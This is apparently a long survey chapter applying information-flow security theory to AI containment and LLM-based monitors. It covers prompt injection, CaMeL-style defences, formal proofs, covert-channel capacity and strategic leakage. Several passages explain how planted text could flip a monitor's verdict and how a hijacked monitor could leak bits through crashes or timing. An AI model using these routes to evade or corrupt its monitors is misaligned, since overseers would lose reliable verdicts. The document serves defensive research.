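A larger system holds many kinds of data and needs rules for where each kind may go. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) assigns every file or variable to a security class and specifies which classes information may flow between. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result belongs to the lowest class that both may flow into. In one of Denning's examples, a database holds medical, financial and criminal records, and a figure computed from medical and financial records may go only to places cleared for both. Classes ordered this way form a mathematical lattice, so a checker can combine the classes of all the inputs to a calculation and compare the combined class once with the destination's. Permitted flows are also transitive, so a sequence of individually safe operations is safe as a whole.

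Denning's model also covers information that flows without being copied. Suppose b is 1 and a program executes "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b is still 1 afterwards, a was not 0, so b reveals something about a even though the assignment never ran. Denning called this an implicit flow.

Denning lists confinement as one application. A system that tracks information flows can relax Lampson's rule that a confined program must be memoryless, and let the program remember anything that does not depend on confidential data. The tax program, for example, could keep a list of tax rates but not the client's salary. Denning left out covert channels such as system load.

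The same machinery can protect data from corruption. *MITRE's Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems (1977)*, a report by Kenneth Biba, ranks programs and data by how far one can rely on them and proposes three policies. Only strict integrity had much lasting influence, according to Young's university lectures, *Foundations of Computer Security*. It reverses the rules for secrecy, which forbid a program to read data above its own level or write to anything below it. Under strict integrity, a program may not read data below its own level or write to anything above it. Van Vleck summarized the integrity rule as "programs never depend on anything less trustworthy" (quoted in Neumann (2024), *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)*, a retrospective on systems that handle several levels of secrecy).

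Purdue University's lectures *Access Control* point out that a program must read a secret to leak it, but can introduce bad data without reading anything. A monitor shielded from every untrustworthy input could still produce false verdicts if its code were faulty or malicious, so integrity always requires some trust in the program.

A monitor breaks both the secrecy rules and the integrity rules. The job records are secret, and they are unreliable because the data centre may have falsified them. From these records the monitor produces a verdict that the inspector may read and governments will act on. The secrecy rules forbid secret records from affecting a verdict that outsiders can read, and the integrity rules forbid unreliable records from affecting a verdict that others rely on. Designers could declare the monitor trusted and exempt it from the rules, but Goguen and Meseguer considered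 such exemptions unnecessarily dangerous and preferred to state precisely how the exempted part may interact with the rest of the system.

### Flows that must pass through the monitor

A lattice cannot express the rule that information may reach the inspector only through the monitor. Its flows are transitive, so if the records may flow to the monitor and the monitor's output may flow to the inspector, the records may also flow directly to the inspector. Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts network traffic. Messages arrive on a "red" side, where their contents go through an encryption unit and their addresses, which the network has to read, go through a bypass. Both then reach a "black" side connected to the network. Red must be able to affect black, but only through the encryption unit or the bypass. Ordinary noninterference can either forbid red to affect black, which blocks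 every message, or allow it without restriction.

The solution, which Rushby credits to Haigh and Young, is to delete fewer commands from the history. An action by red stays in the history if the encryption unit or the bypass acts after it and could have passed its effects on to black. Red's other actions are deleted, and deleting them must not change what black sees. On a longer route, an action stays only if a chain of later actions follows it in the right order, with each step permitted. In the toy monitor, a job record may affect what the inspector sees only after the monitor has processed it. If the record changes the display before then, it has reached the inspector by another route, and the system violates the property.

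In Rushby's smaller example, one party can store the number 1 and another can store the number 2. A third adds the stored numbers and puts the sum in a place that a fourth can read. This system is secure, because the first two parties affect the fourth only through the third. If the fourth party's command instead computed the sum directly from the stored numbers, the system would be insecure, although the fourth party might read the same number.

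These definitions are easy to get wrong. Goguen and Meseguer proposed a way to express such policies in 1982, but it turned out to be incorrect. Rushby argued that Haigh and Young's theorem for verifying these policies was probably also wrong, or else applied to very few systems. He used a computer to check the proof of his replacement theorem.

Rushby leaves the behaviour of the encryption unit and the bypass as a separate problem, and his definition leaves the same gap for monitors. The numbered monitor satisfies it because the size of the job reaches the inspector through the monitor, as the policy requires. A specification therefore needs both Rushby's condition, which ensures that there is no way around the monitor, and the disclosure condition, which limits what the monitor itself may pass on.

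### Why no tool can check every program

Given a precise definition, one might hope for a tool that takes any program and reports whether it can leak. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, showed that no such tool can exist. Suppose x is confidential, y is public, and f is any program that takes x as its input. Consider the statement:

if f(x) halts then y := 0

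A program halts if it finishes rather than running forever. If f(x) halts, the program changes y, which then carries information about x; otherwise, no information flows. A tool that could decide whether this statement leaks could therefore decide whether f halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

The result shows that no single procedure can give the right answer for all programs. One can still prove that a particular program is safe, or reject programs whose safety is unclear. Denning and Denning took the second approach. Their method checks whether the text of a program specifies a forbidden flow, even in a part that could never run. A compiler can do this while it translates the program, and they proved that any program the method accepts is secure. However, the method rejects some secure programs. For example, "if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y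 := z" never copies z to y, because x cannot be both zero and not zero, but the method rejects the program if z is not allowed to flow to y. Denning and Denning saw no reason to think that such rejections could be avoided.

Lampson's approach avoids the question. The supervisor restricts what any confined program can do, so it does not have to predict what a particular program will do. The designers then have to prove something only about the supervisor, a single program they wrote themselves, rather than about every program someone might run on it.

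The restrictions can leak information. Denning describes a program written to attempt a forbidden operation when a secret has a certain value. The system stops the operation, but the program's owner can learn the secret from the record of aborted operations. The system could stop keeping such records, but this would make unintentional errors harder to find.

Alfonseca and colleagues made a similar argument about undecidability in AI safety in 2021. They argued that humans cannot guarantee control over intelligent machines in general, since a method for doing so would solve the halting problem. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes part of this argument. Alfonseca and colleagues relied on Rice's theorem, which is roughly that no procedure can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. Fox finds that the theorem does not in general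 settle whether a procedure can decide if an arbitrary machine is contained, so such a procedure may exist. The outcome does not affect Lampson's problem, because the dispute is about a trait of the machine and Lampson's confinement is not such a trait.

### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating system core that provides only a few basic services. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, reported in 2013 a computer-checked proof that its 8,830 lines of C code enforce a policy on information flow. The kernel divides a machine into partitions, each of which can hold a large application or even a whole copy of Linux, and the policy states which partitions may send information to which. The proof assumes the worst about the software inside them: every program is malicious, they all cooperate, and they know the kernel's code and configuration. It therefore confines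 arbitrary programs, as Lampson wanted.

The definition of security compares two runs, as the toy monitor's no-leak condition does. If two states of the machine look alike to a partition, to the scheduler that decides whose turn it is, and to every other partition allowed to send it information, then the states reached after the same number of steps must also look alike to that partition. Murray and colleagues chose this definition over one based on deleting commands because the partitions take turns on a fixed timetable. Every partition may know the timetable, so there is no point in hiding that another has had its turn.

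The team built on two earlier proofs. One showed that the C code conforms to a more abstract description of the kernel. The other, on integrity, showed that every change to the system's state is one the running program has authority to make. The integrity proof establishes part of the no-command condition, since a partition without authority to write to a monitor's rules cannot overwrite them. It does not determine how the monitor's own code responds to data it is supposed to read.

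Turning an abstract description into real code raises a problem peculiar to secrecy. Suppose the description lets the kernel hand out any free identification number. Code that picks an even number when a secret bit is 0 and an odd number when it is 1 meets the description but leaks the bit. Murray and colleagues therefore had to remove every open choice that user programs could observe, which took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

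The proof also exposed channels that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. A capability is an unforgeable reference that grants access to an object, and the kernel deletes the object when its last capability disappears. A partition could therefore delete its own capability to find out whether another partition still held one. The team fixed this by keeping a spare copy that no partition can reach of every capability that crosses a boundary, so that no partition ever deletes the last one. Interrupts, which devices use to signal the processor, could also carry information between partitions. The proof requires the system to disable all of them except the timer, so programs have to keep checking whether a device has something for them.

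A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for its security claim to hold. For the 2013 proof, this included the compiler, the hardware, the code that starts the machine and about 450 lines of assembly. The proof applies to a machine with one processor, on which devices are not allowed to write directly to memory. Murray and Sewell (2013) soon reported that the security theorems also applied to the compiled kernel, so users no longer had to trust the compiler. They still have to trust the hardware, and Neumann notes that software cannot be trustworthy if the hardware is not.

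The largest exclusion is timing. The model records timer ticks but not how long operations take between them. A partition can overrun its turn by making a kernel request just before the turn ends, and partitions can affect one another's speed through shared caches. Murray and colleagues list remedies such as refusing late requests and clearing the caches between turns. They leave the choice to whoever deploys the system, because each remedy reduces performance, and they argue that on modern commodity hardware one can reduce timing channels but not fully eliminate them. Mullen's demonstration on Multics used a timing channel.

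### Proofs that make no assumptions about the AI

Two recent projects apply the same idea to AI systems by proving something about what surrounds the AI. The smaller is a prototype in which an AI writes programs inside a box. The user specifies what must be true before and after a program runs, and the AI must supply a proof that its program meets the specification. Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, then checks the proof. This check is routine even though finding the proof may be hard, so the user does not have to decide whether an arbitrary program is acceptable.

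The programs are written in Imp, a tiny language so limited that they satisfy Lampson's rules almost automatically. The developers measured a "verification burden", the extra effort of supplying a proof once the program exists, and found ratios between 1.5 and 4.2. These ratios come from toy tasks, so they are weak evidence of the effort needed to prove things about a program that uses files, networks and clocks. A loose specification also allows several correct programs, and an AI can encode information in its choice among them.

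Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, verify a more realistic target, the software through which an AI agent acts on the world. Their example is PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building such agents. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The proof treats the AI as a procedure with no contents that may return any action of the permitted type, and the checker must show that the framework enforces its policy for every such action. The result therefore does not depend on how capable the AI is, how its developers trained it or what it is trying to do.

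The proof has two main parts. The first shows that an abstract model of the framework obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. The second shows that a concrete model matches the abstract model at each step, so each event at the boundary corresponds to one the abstract model permits. An AI pipeline wrote the specification, the models and the proof. To keep the pipeline from defining safety as whatever the code already did, Moon and Varshney put an information barrier around the step that derives the safety properties.

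The guarantee assumes that the agent can affect the outside only through the verified interface. Faults in the hardware, the operating system or the Python software that runs the framework could break this assumption, and Moon and Varshney recommend an ordinary sandbox underneath as a second layer. The policy is part of the trusted computing base, so if it permits too much, the proof will still be valid but the rule being enforced will be inadequate.

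The theorem also differs in kind from noninterference. It concerns whether each event complies with the policy, so it can establish that an agent never contacts an unapproved address. It does not compare two runs, as noninterference does, to determine whether a secret influenced which approved action the agent chose. An agent that may write to either of two approved files can therefore send one bit with each write, through its choice of file, while complying with the policy.

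## Refusing commands from anyone but the principal

An outsider can break the no-command condition by getting a service to use a permission that the outsider lacks, without altering the service's code or stored rules. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gave this kind of service its name and described a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

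### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The staff let it write to any file there so that it could record statistics about its use. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file entered that. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write in SYSX, found that it could, and let it overwrite the billing records.

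Checking the identity of the service did not help, because this was the genuine, unaltered compiler, with a permission it needed. Inspecting file names would not have solved the problem either, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and some might have had legitimate access to SYSX. Blocking writes only to BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have had to add each new one to the list. Hardy noted that the code for debugging output was correct when first written and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler its extra permission.

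The compiler acted on two authorities, its own and the user's, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given request. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them. That would have protected the billing file, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and the system had permissions other than file access.

Hardy's solution was the capability, which combines the name of an object with permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and for nothing else in SYSX. A user who wanted debugging output would hand over a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no capability to hand over for it, so the attack could not start, and nobody would have to check names.

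A monitor could make the compiler's mistake if it kept its limit in a file and also wrote reports to files that the data centre named. With capabilities, the component that reads job records can have access to only the records and the display, while only the component that checks the principal's signature has a capability for the limit. A job record then couldn't cause the monitor to overwrite the limit. But the component that reads the records still has to apply the limit correctly, which is harder to ensure if that component is a language model.

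### A reader that may obey what it reads

The programmers who wrote the compiler could at least keep the two kinds of request separate in its code. But a language model receives the principal's rule and the records it has to judge as a single sequence of text. If something in the records changes what the model does, engineers call it prompt injection. In a monitor this breaches the no-command condition, because whoever wrote the record has changed the rule the monitor actually applies.

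The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C warns against the comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never runs the data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anybody will ever fully fix the problem.

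Developers label text by its source, for example as from the user or from a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer the source of a text from how it sounds rather than from its label. Even before the model had produced any output, the degree of this confusion predicted whether an attack would succeed. Labelling the job records as evidence therefore does not reliably stop the monitor from following commands in them.

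A designer can also show the model less. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which tests models that judge an agent's actions one call at a time, defines a judge's "prompt-injection surface" as the share of its input that an attacker may control. A judge that does not see the results of the agent's earlier actions has almost no surface, but it also has less evidence. That loss may be small, since Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, cite research showing that monitors often do better when they see less. One monitor they test has an extractor that quotes passages from the record and an evaluator that scores only the quotes. This reduces the surface but does not remove it, because the quotes are still an outsider's words. A data diode, which carries signals in only one direction, does not remove it either, because the records still have to reach the monitor.

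### Rules that the model cannot change

David C's main advice is to assume that someone will fool the model, and to use ordinary code outside the model to limit what it can then do. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion that a model that processes a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. This rule works for access to files and networks, but it cannot work for a monitor's verdict, because the data centre must not be able to issue verdicts about itself.

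*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) takes the idea of outside rules furthest. Two parties write down conditions that must always hold, and an AI agent works inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which runs each action only if the agent first supplies a valid proof that the action meets the conditions. In the paper's example, a travel agent's AI may send a family's passport only to the consulate. A message planted in its email gets it to try another address, but the Airlock refuses because no valid proof exists for that address. The Airlock doesn't have to recognise the message as an attack.

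The guarantee holds for any agent, including a hijacked one, but it covers only conditions that the parties can state formally. For other questions, such as whether a hotel suits a family, the parties choose a model and a prompt when they sign, and treat the model's answer as true. A monitor has to answer many questions of this kind, and the proof does not protect the model that answers them.

### Planning without reading untrusted text

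CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, divides the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
2. A quarantined model, which cannot use any tools, reads the untrusted text and returns values that the plan asks for, such as an email address.
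3. An interpreter runs the plan and tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tags and allows or denies the call.

Suppose the plan is to find Bob's address in some messages and write to him. Planted text can lead the quarantined model to return the wrong address, but it cannot add a step to the plan. A policy that accepts only trusted recipients blocks the message, because the address is tagged as coming from untrusted text. The drawback is that the policy also blocks the message when the address is right.

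In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) measured that drawback on 15 openly available models, most of them small. They also compared CaMeL with their own design, CapLite, and with three defences in which the agent's own model writes the rules that code then enforces.

| Defence | What the agent's model writes | Successful attacks in 13,935 attempts | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
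| None | – | 2,322 | 50.2% |
| Progent | A policy on permitted actions | 676 | 40.6% |
| IPIGuard | A graph of planned tool calls | 435 | 35.7% |
| DRIFT | A planned sequence and a checklist | 214 | 34.9% |
| CaMeL | A program | 20 | 27.2% |
| CapLite | Proposals that fixed code checks | 0 | 29.0% |

When a model wrote the rules about what was allowed, its mistakes let attacks through. Larger models did no better, and in one family the attack success rate against Progent rose from 3.0% with the smallest model to 14.2% with the largest. CaMeL's mistakes were mostly programs that did not run, which made the system less useful but no less secure. CapLite takes its rules from the tools' documentation and commits to every action that changes something before it reads any untrusted text. It then allows such an action only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other target exactly.

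The score of zero excludes 20 of the 949 test cases, in which the attacker wanted only to get a sentence into the agent's final answer. Xu and colleagues did not count these because CapLite does not defend against them. This is reasonable for an assistant that sends money and email, but an attacker would want to control a monitor's final answer because that answer is its verdict.

In other tests, CaMeL also blocked most attacks but left many tasks unfinished. On the new cases in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence and 2.5% of the time with CaMeL, which completed only 27.5% of its tasks. PromptArmor, a rival defence, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of its tasks.

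The protection can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The first agent fetched the data, which contained planted text, and the second had it summarised. Neither changed its plan. But the second agent included the summary in its request to the third. The third treated the whole request as its user's instruction, so it also emailed the data to an outsider. In wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never when the agents passed instructions and data through separate channels. A monitor split into an extractor and an evaluator needs the same separation, because otherwise the evaluator can treat the extractor's output as instructions.

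CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, so they cannot detect that a necessary call is missing. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security agent that must resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. Their extension, CaMeLoT, turns the plan into a finite-state machine and checks every path through it before anything runs. It caught all seven of their deliberately unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. However, they had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express. A principal could use such a check to make sure that every path through a monitor's plan ends in a verdict, but not that the verdict is right.

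### A fixed list of verdicts

Limiting a monitor to a few verdicts, such as "clear" and "alarm", keeps a hijacked model from sending an inspector free text or calling a tool, but an outsider can still influence which verdict it gives. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. A planner writes all the branches of a plan in advance, and a quarantined model answers questions about the screen, many of them with yes or no. Outsiders cannot add a branch, but misleading content on the screen can produce a false answer and make the agent follow the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried comparing the screen with the web page's underlying code and asking a second model, and found weaknesses in both checks.

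A monitor with two verdicts follows a plan with two branches, and text in a record can still affect which branch it takes. If that text gets the monitor to display "clear" for a job of 300 chips when the limit is 100, the effect is the same as when the obedient monitor accepted an unsigned "limit 500". The fixed list of verdicts limits the harm to a wrong verdict, but the monitor still violates the no-command condition.

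### Which defences survive a worst-case model

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove or refute the security of small example agents, whereas tests cover only the attacks that somebody tried. In most of these agents, a trusted planner fixes the plan before the model reads any untrusted text. A runtime monitor then allows or denies every tool call and every reading of untrusted text. It applies fixed rules to requests rather than judging behaviour. In the worst case, the attacker writes the untrusted text and chooses which parts the model follows, and when.

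Noninterference would be too strict here. A calendar assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal when its user is free. Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference agent, which has the same plan and the same gate but a model that never follows untrusted text. A system leaks a pair of secrets if two runs, one with each secret, get the same input from the attacker but show the attacker different things. If Leaks(X) is the set of all pairs that system X leaks, the agent is relatively secure when

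Leaks(agent) ⊆ Leaks(reference)

Suppose planted text gets the assistant to send the user's calendar to the attacker. The reference agent would have sent it in reply to a genuine meeting request, so the assistant passes. If planted text also gets the assistant to send a password-reset code, the assistant fails, because no input leads the reference agent to send one.

Of Dongol's 25 examples, ten are secure, nine leak, and six depend on further assumptions, such as what the attacker can observe. Some of the secure verdicts cover only the attack in the example. The main defences come out as follows:

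| Defence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the tools that planted text could call before the model reads any | Secure | The gate denies every planted call |
| Revoke them after the first reading | Leaks | A planted call can come first |
| Mark untrusted text for the model | Leaks, unless the model respects the marks | A worst-case model ignores them |
| User approves the use of a tool | Leaks | A planted call can use up the approval |
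| User approves the exact message | Secure, unless the attacker can time messages | Only the approved message goes out |
| Quarantined model without tags | Leaks | It can copy secrets into an answer that the plan sends |
| Quarantined model with CaMeL-style tags | Secure, if refusals stay hidden and the plan does not branch on a tagged answer | The gate stops private values, including in honest replies |

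The first row has the most general proof, which Dongol calls the fence theorem. It holds for every plan if each piece of planted text triggers a single call and if neither the secrets nor the gate's replies affect when the model obeys. The gate must not restore the tools while the model still holds untrusted text. A service that runs continuously can therefore regain them only by starting a new session that clears everything the model has read, much as Lampson required a confined program to be memoryless.

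This defence is better suited to monitors than to assistants. An email assistant often has to send something after reading a message, and revoking its tools would prevent that. A monitor only needs to issue a verdict after reading a record, so its designer can revoke everything else with little loss of function.

Relative security is weaker than it may sound. A gate that denies every call passes the test. So does an agent that reveals a whole secret, if the reference agent would answer one yes-or-no guess about it, because for any two secrets some guess tells them apart. Dongol also gives a stricter definition that rejects such an agent. More importantly for monitors, the study covers only leaks, not attacks that change what an agent does without revealing anything. If planted text switched a monitor permanently to "clear", the display would no longer depend on any secret, and the monitor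 would pass. The proofs therefore show how to preserve the no-leak condition when a model follows the wrong orders, but they do not establish the no-command condition.

### Why a proof about code excludes takeover

For ordinary programs, a much stronger result is available. Attackers often take over a system by getting it to run code that they supply, and engineers find it hard to list all the ways this can happen. According to the essay *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, they don't have to, if they can prove almost anything about the program:

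1. Suppose that a program provably meets its specification for every possible input.
2. Suppose also that the specification forbids at least one behaviour that other code in the same language could produce.
3. If some input let an attacker run any code at all, the attacker could choose code with the forbidden behaviour.
4. The program would then violate its specification, which contradicts the proof. No such input exists.

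The essay's example is an online service that adds positive numbers. Proving that every output is positive is enough to rule out a complete takeover, because an attacker who could run any code could make the service return zero. The specification does not have to mention attacks. But this weak specification would still allow a flaw that let outsiders choose which positive number the service returned.

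The toy monitor's complete specification is to display "alarm" exactly when a job uses more chips than the limit the principal last signed. A proof that the monitor meets this specification would rule out both injected code and subtler interference with the verdict, as long as the hardware and the rest of the trusted computing base worked correctly. The same reasoning applies to the ordinary code around a language model, such as the gate and the signature check.

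This argument does not carry over to the model itself. Nobody can write the corresponding specification for a verdict on whether an AI agent's behaviour is harmful. Pramod and colleagues say that the full set of harmful intentions is unknowable in advance, so that any safety specification is incomplete. One can prove something like "the system displays only 'clear' or 'alarm'", which forbids many behaviours. But if a gate discards every other output, that statement is true whatever the model does. The third step then fails, because an attacker with complete control of the model still could not produce a forbidden output. The proof would remain valid even if an outsider chose every verdict.

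The essay limits its claim in a similar way, to systems whose learned components are implementation details that the specification doesn't mention. In a monitor built on a language model, however, learned judgement is the main function. Its designers can still move every rule with an exact form, such as a limit on chips, into ordinary code and prove that code correct. For the remaining judgements they have to rely on tests, which can be misleading. Dongol cites a study by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks adapted to each defence got past twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero.

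## How much can still leak, and how much harm it can do

Designers who cannot prove that a monitor's language model obeys only its principal can still limit how much information the model leaks. They can use information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, to calculate how much a display that shows only "clear" or "alarm" can pass on.

### The capacity of a verdict

A channel's capacity is the most information it can reliably carry, in bits per use or per second. Let X be the signal that the sender chooses and Y the signal that the receiver sees. The entropy H(X) measures how uncertain the receiver is about X beforehand, and H(X | Y) measures the uncertainty that remains after seeing Y. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, define capacity per use as the largest difference that the sender can achieve by varying how often it uses each signal:

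C = max [H(X) − H(X | Y)]

If the receiver can tell k signals apart, the capacity C cannot exceed log₂ k. It reaches this limit when there is no noise and the sender uses all k signals equally often. Official documents of the period often call capacity "bandwidth". Moskowitz and Kang objected because "bandwidth" already meant the range of frequencies in a signal.

Suppose the toy monitor displays one verdict an hour. With two possible answers, each verdict carries at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so the display can carry at most 24 bits a day, including what the parties agreed to disclose. An honest monitor that raises an alarm once in 1,000 hours conveys only about 0.27 bits a day, because the inspector can nearly always guess the verdict beforehand. The 24-bit limit covers the case where somebody has taken over the monitor and uses every verdict as code.

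A blank display may count as a third answer. If a hijacked monitor can crash on purpose, the bound rises from 24 bits a day to 24 × log₂ 3, or about 38. The designers can bring it back to 24 by making the display show "alarm" whenever no verdict arrives, but then every fault triggers an alarm, even when the monitored AI has done nothing wrong.

Variable timing adds much more. If the monitor can show its verdict at any second of the hour, and the inspector has a clock, there are 3,600 × 2 = 7,200 possible signals. Each carries up to 12.8 bits, which makes about 308 bits a day. Even a monitor that only ever displays "clear" can send information if it chooses whether to take one hour or two over each verdict. To find its capacity, one counts the patterns that fit into a given time. A pattern that fills t hours ends with either a one-hour or a two-hour verdict, so the number of patterns is

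N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2)

This gives 75,025 patterns in 24 hours, enough to encode 16 bits. In *Simple Timing Channels*, Moskowitz and Miller (1994) studied noiseless channels of this kind, whose signals differ only in how long they take.

A fixed schedule removes the timing channel. A separate component holds each verdict and displays it exactly on the hour, whether the monitor needed one minute or fifty. This can delay a true alarm by almost an hour. The gateway device that Cankaya and colleagues propose for data centres also removes timing signals, because later checks on hashed data cannot detect them.

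Adding noise also lowers capacity, but it is a poor solution for a monitor because it makes some verdicts wrong. If a random device reversed one verdict in ten, the capacity would fall from 1 bit to 0.53 bits per verdict, and a tenth of the verdicts would be wrong. Moskowitz and Kang found a similar problem in a database that accepts an update only if all its users agree, where one user can signal to another by refusing. Random refusals hide the signal, but if 15 users each refuse at random 30% of the time, an update that nobody means to block needs 211 attempts on average.

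### Official limits on covert channels

The US Department of Defense included guidance on covert channels in its criteria for evaluating secure computers, which it first published in 1983 and adopted as a standard in 1985. The National Computer Security Center (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, explained how to apply it. (This is the covert-channel guide from the Rainbow Books.) The main thresholds were:

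| Rate | Bits in a day | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 8,640,000 | Faster channels seem inappropriate in a secure system |
| 1 bit per second | 86,400 | Reduce channels to this rate or below wherever possible |
| 0.1 bits per second | 8,640 | Audit the use of faster channels and ignore slower ones |

The highest figure was roughly the speed of an old computer terminal. The guide's worked examples come from the Secure Xenix operating system. One channel used a table of files that one program could fill and another could test, and it had a capacity of about 48 bits per second. The directory-removal channel known from Unix carried about 0.5 bits per second.

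By these standards, the leak through the hourly verdict is negligible. At 24 bits a day, it is 360 times slower than the lowest threshold and would take more than 900 million years to send a terabyte of model weights. The version with variable timing is still 28 times slower than that threshold.

The thresholds were a compromise, since closing or slowing channels makes a computer slower for everyone. The National Computer Security Center conceded that the two lower figures were "not justified based on any specific policy", and gave two examples to show that a suitable limit depends on the secret. In the first, a system processes up to 10,000 satellite images of about two million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the rate the guidance considered too high, leaks 18 images an hour, which is less than 0.2% of the collection. An audit would probably catch a leak that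 lasted that long. In the second, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel at the lowest threshold, 0.1 bits per second, leaks a whole key in under 11 minutes. The Center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that a key would expire before anybody could finish sending it.

According to the guide, an audit trail cannot in general reveal what somebody leaked, because the sender can encrypt it first. Covert channel use can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary work, since both consist of the same permitted operations.

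Designers still limit leak rates in much the same way. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes a filter for AI agents' outgoing messages. The filter gives each destination a budget of hidden bits, which refills at a set rate. It estimates how many hidden bits a suspicious message could carry and subtracts that number from the budget. Once the budget is empty, the filter delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

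### Why a rate limit does not protect a short secret

The encryption key was already a small secret, and some secrets are much smaller. Moskowitz and Kang argued that capacity alone is the wrong measure for them, because it describes what a channel can carry in the long run. They illustrated this with a noiseless channel that slows down as it is used. The first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second takes two, the third four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the long-run rate is

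n / (2ⁿ − 1) → 0 as n grows

A channel with zero capacity can still leak information. One such channel delivers a four-bit message perfectly in 15 ticks. Another sends 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) likewise treats Shannon's measure as suitable for a channel that somebody uses many times, but not for an adversary who sees only one output or a few.

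Moskowitz and Kang proposed a "small message criterion" to supplement capacity. For a given system, it would specify what length of message may leak, in how much time and with what accuracy. They did not recommend particular values.

A monitor that gives one verdict an hour would fail any criterion that requires a single bit to stay secret for longer than an hour. Suppose a rival wants to know whether a company has started training its next large model. A hijacked monitor can reveal this with its next verdict. Limiting the monitor to one verdict a week would only delay the leak, and the fact might still be valuable a week later.

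### The strategic confinement argument

Small secrets matter more if the sender can work out which one to send. In his June 2026 note on strategic confinement, Christian Schroeder de Witt of the University of Oxford argues that this breaks the link between how much leaks and how much harm follows. He begins with Lampson's bill, but supposes that the customer can no longer use masking. The billing code is too complicated or too proprietary for her to run or certify, and she can check only that the amount looks plausible. Her one remaining guarantee is an upper bound on the number of bits that the bills can carry. He then adds three premises:

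1. The service and its owner can reason about what to send and how to read it. An ordinary program has no reason to prefer the most damaging part of a client's accounts to any other part.
2. They share background knowledge. Two people who have to meet in a city without having agreed on a place may both go to the main station, because each expects the other to think of it. In the same way, the service and the owner can settle on which fact is worth sending without using the channel to discuss it.
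3. Some harmful fact about the data is very short. Whether a person has a certain diagnosis, or is likely to default on a loan, takes one bit.

If all three hold, the channel needs to carry only the answer to a question both sides already have in mind. A one-bit bound then correctly limits the information leaked but still allows the worst harm. Schroeder de Witt concludes that a bound on leakage need not imply a bound on harm.

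He argues that the sender's choice of what to preserve is new, anticipating the objection that the sender is merely compressing data, which Lampson's analysis already allowed for. A sender that compresses the accounts at random does little damage with one bit, but one that looks for the most damaging fact may do nearly all the damage possible.

The argument applies to strategic agents of any kind, but Schroeder de Witt thinks it applies especially well to AI agents that learn their behaviour. Nobody can completely specify what these agents should do, so nobody can completely certify them. Agents that learn to cooperate can also settle on any one of many equally good conventions, and an observer who cannot repeat their training generally cannot predict which. He expects more capable overseers to be of limited help, because they mostly get better at finding and narrowing channels, while more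 capable agents get better at using whatever capacity remains.

According to Schroeder de Witt, a bound on leakage still supports a conclusion about harm if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and the receiver do not share enough knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

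The third condition is easy to meet when doing harm requires many bits. Somebody who wants to copy a model's weights gains almost nothing from 24 bits. The condition is much harder to meet when the secret is a yes-or-no fact. If both answers are equally likely, the fact has an entropy of one bit, which the hourly display can carry in its first verdict. The entropy is even lower for a fact that would surprise the receiver, only 0.08 bits if the receiver gives it a 1% chance of being true.

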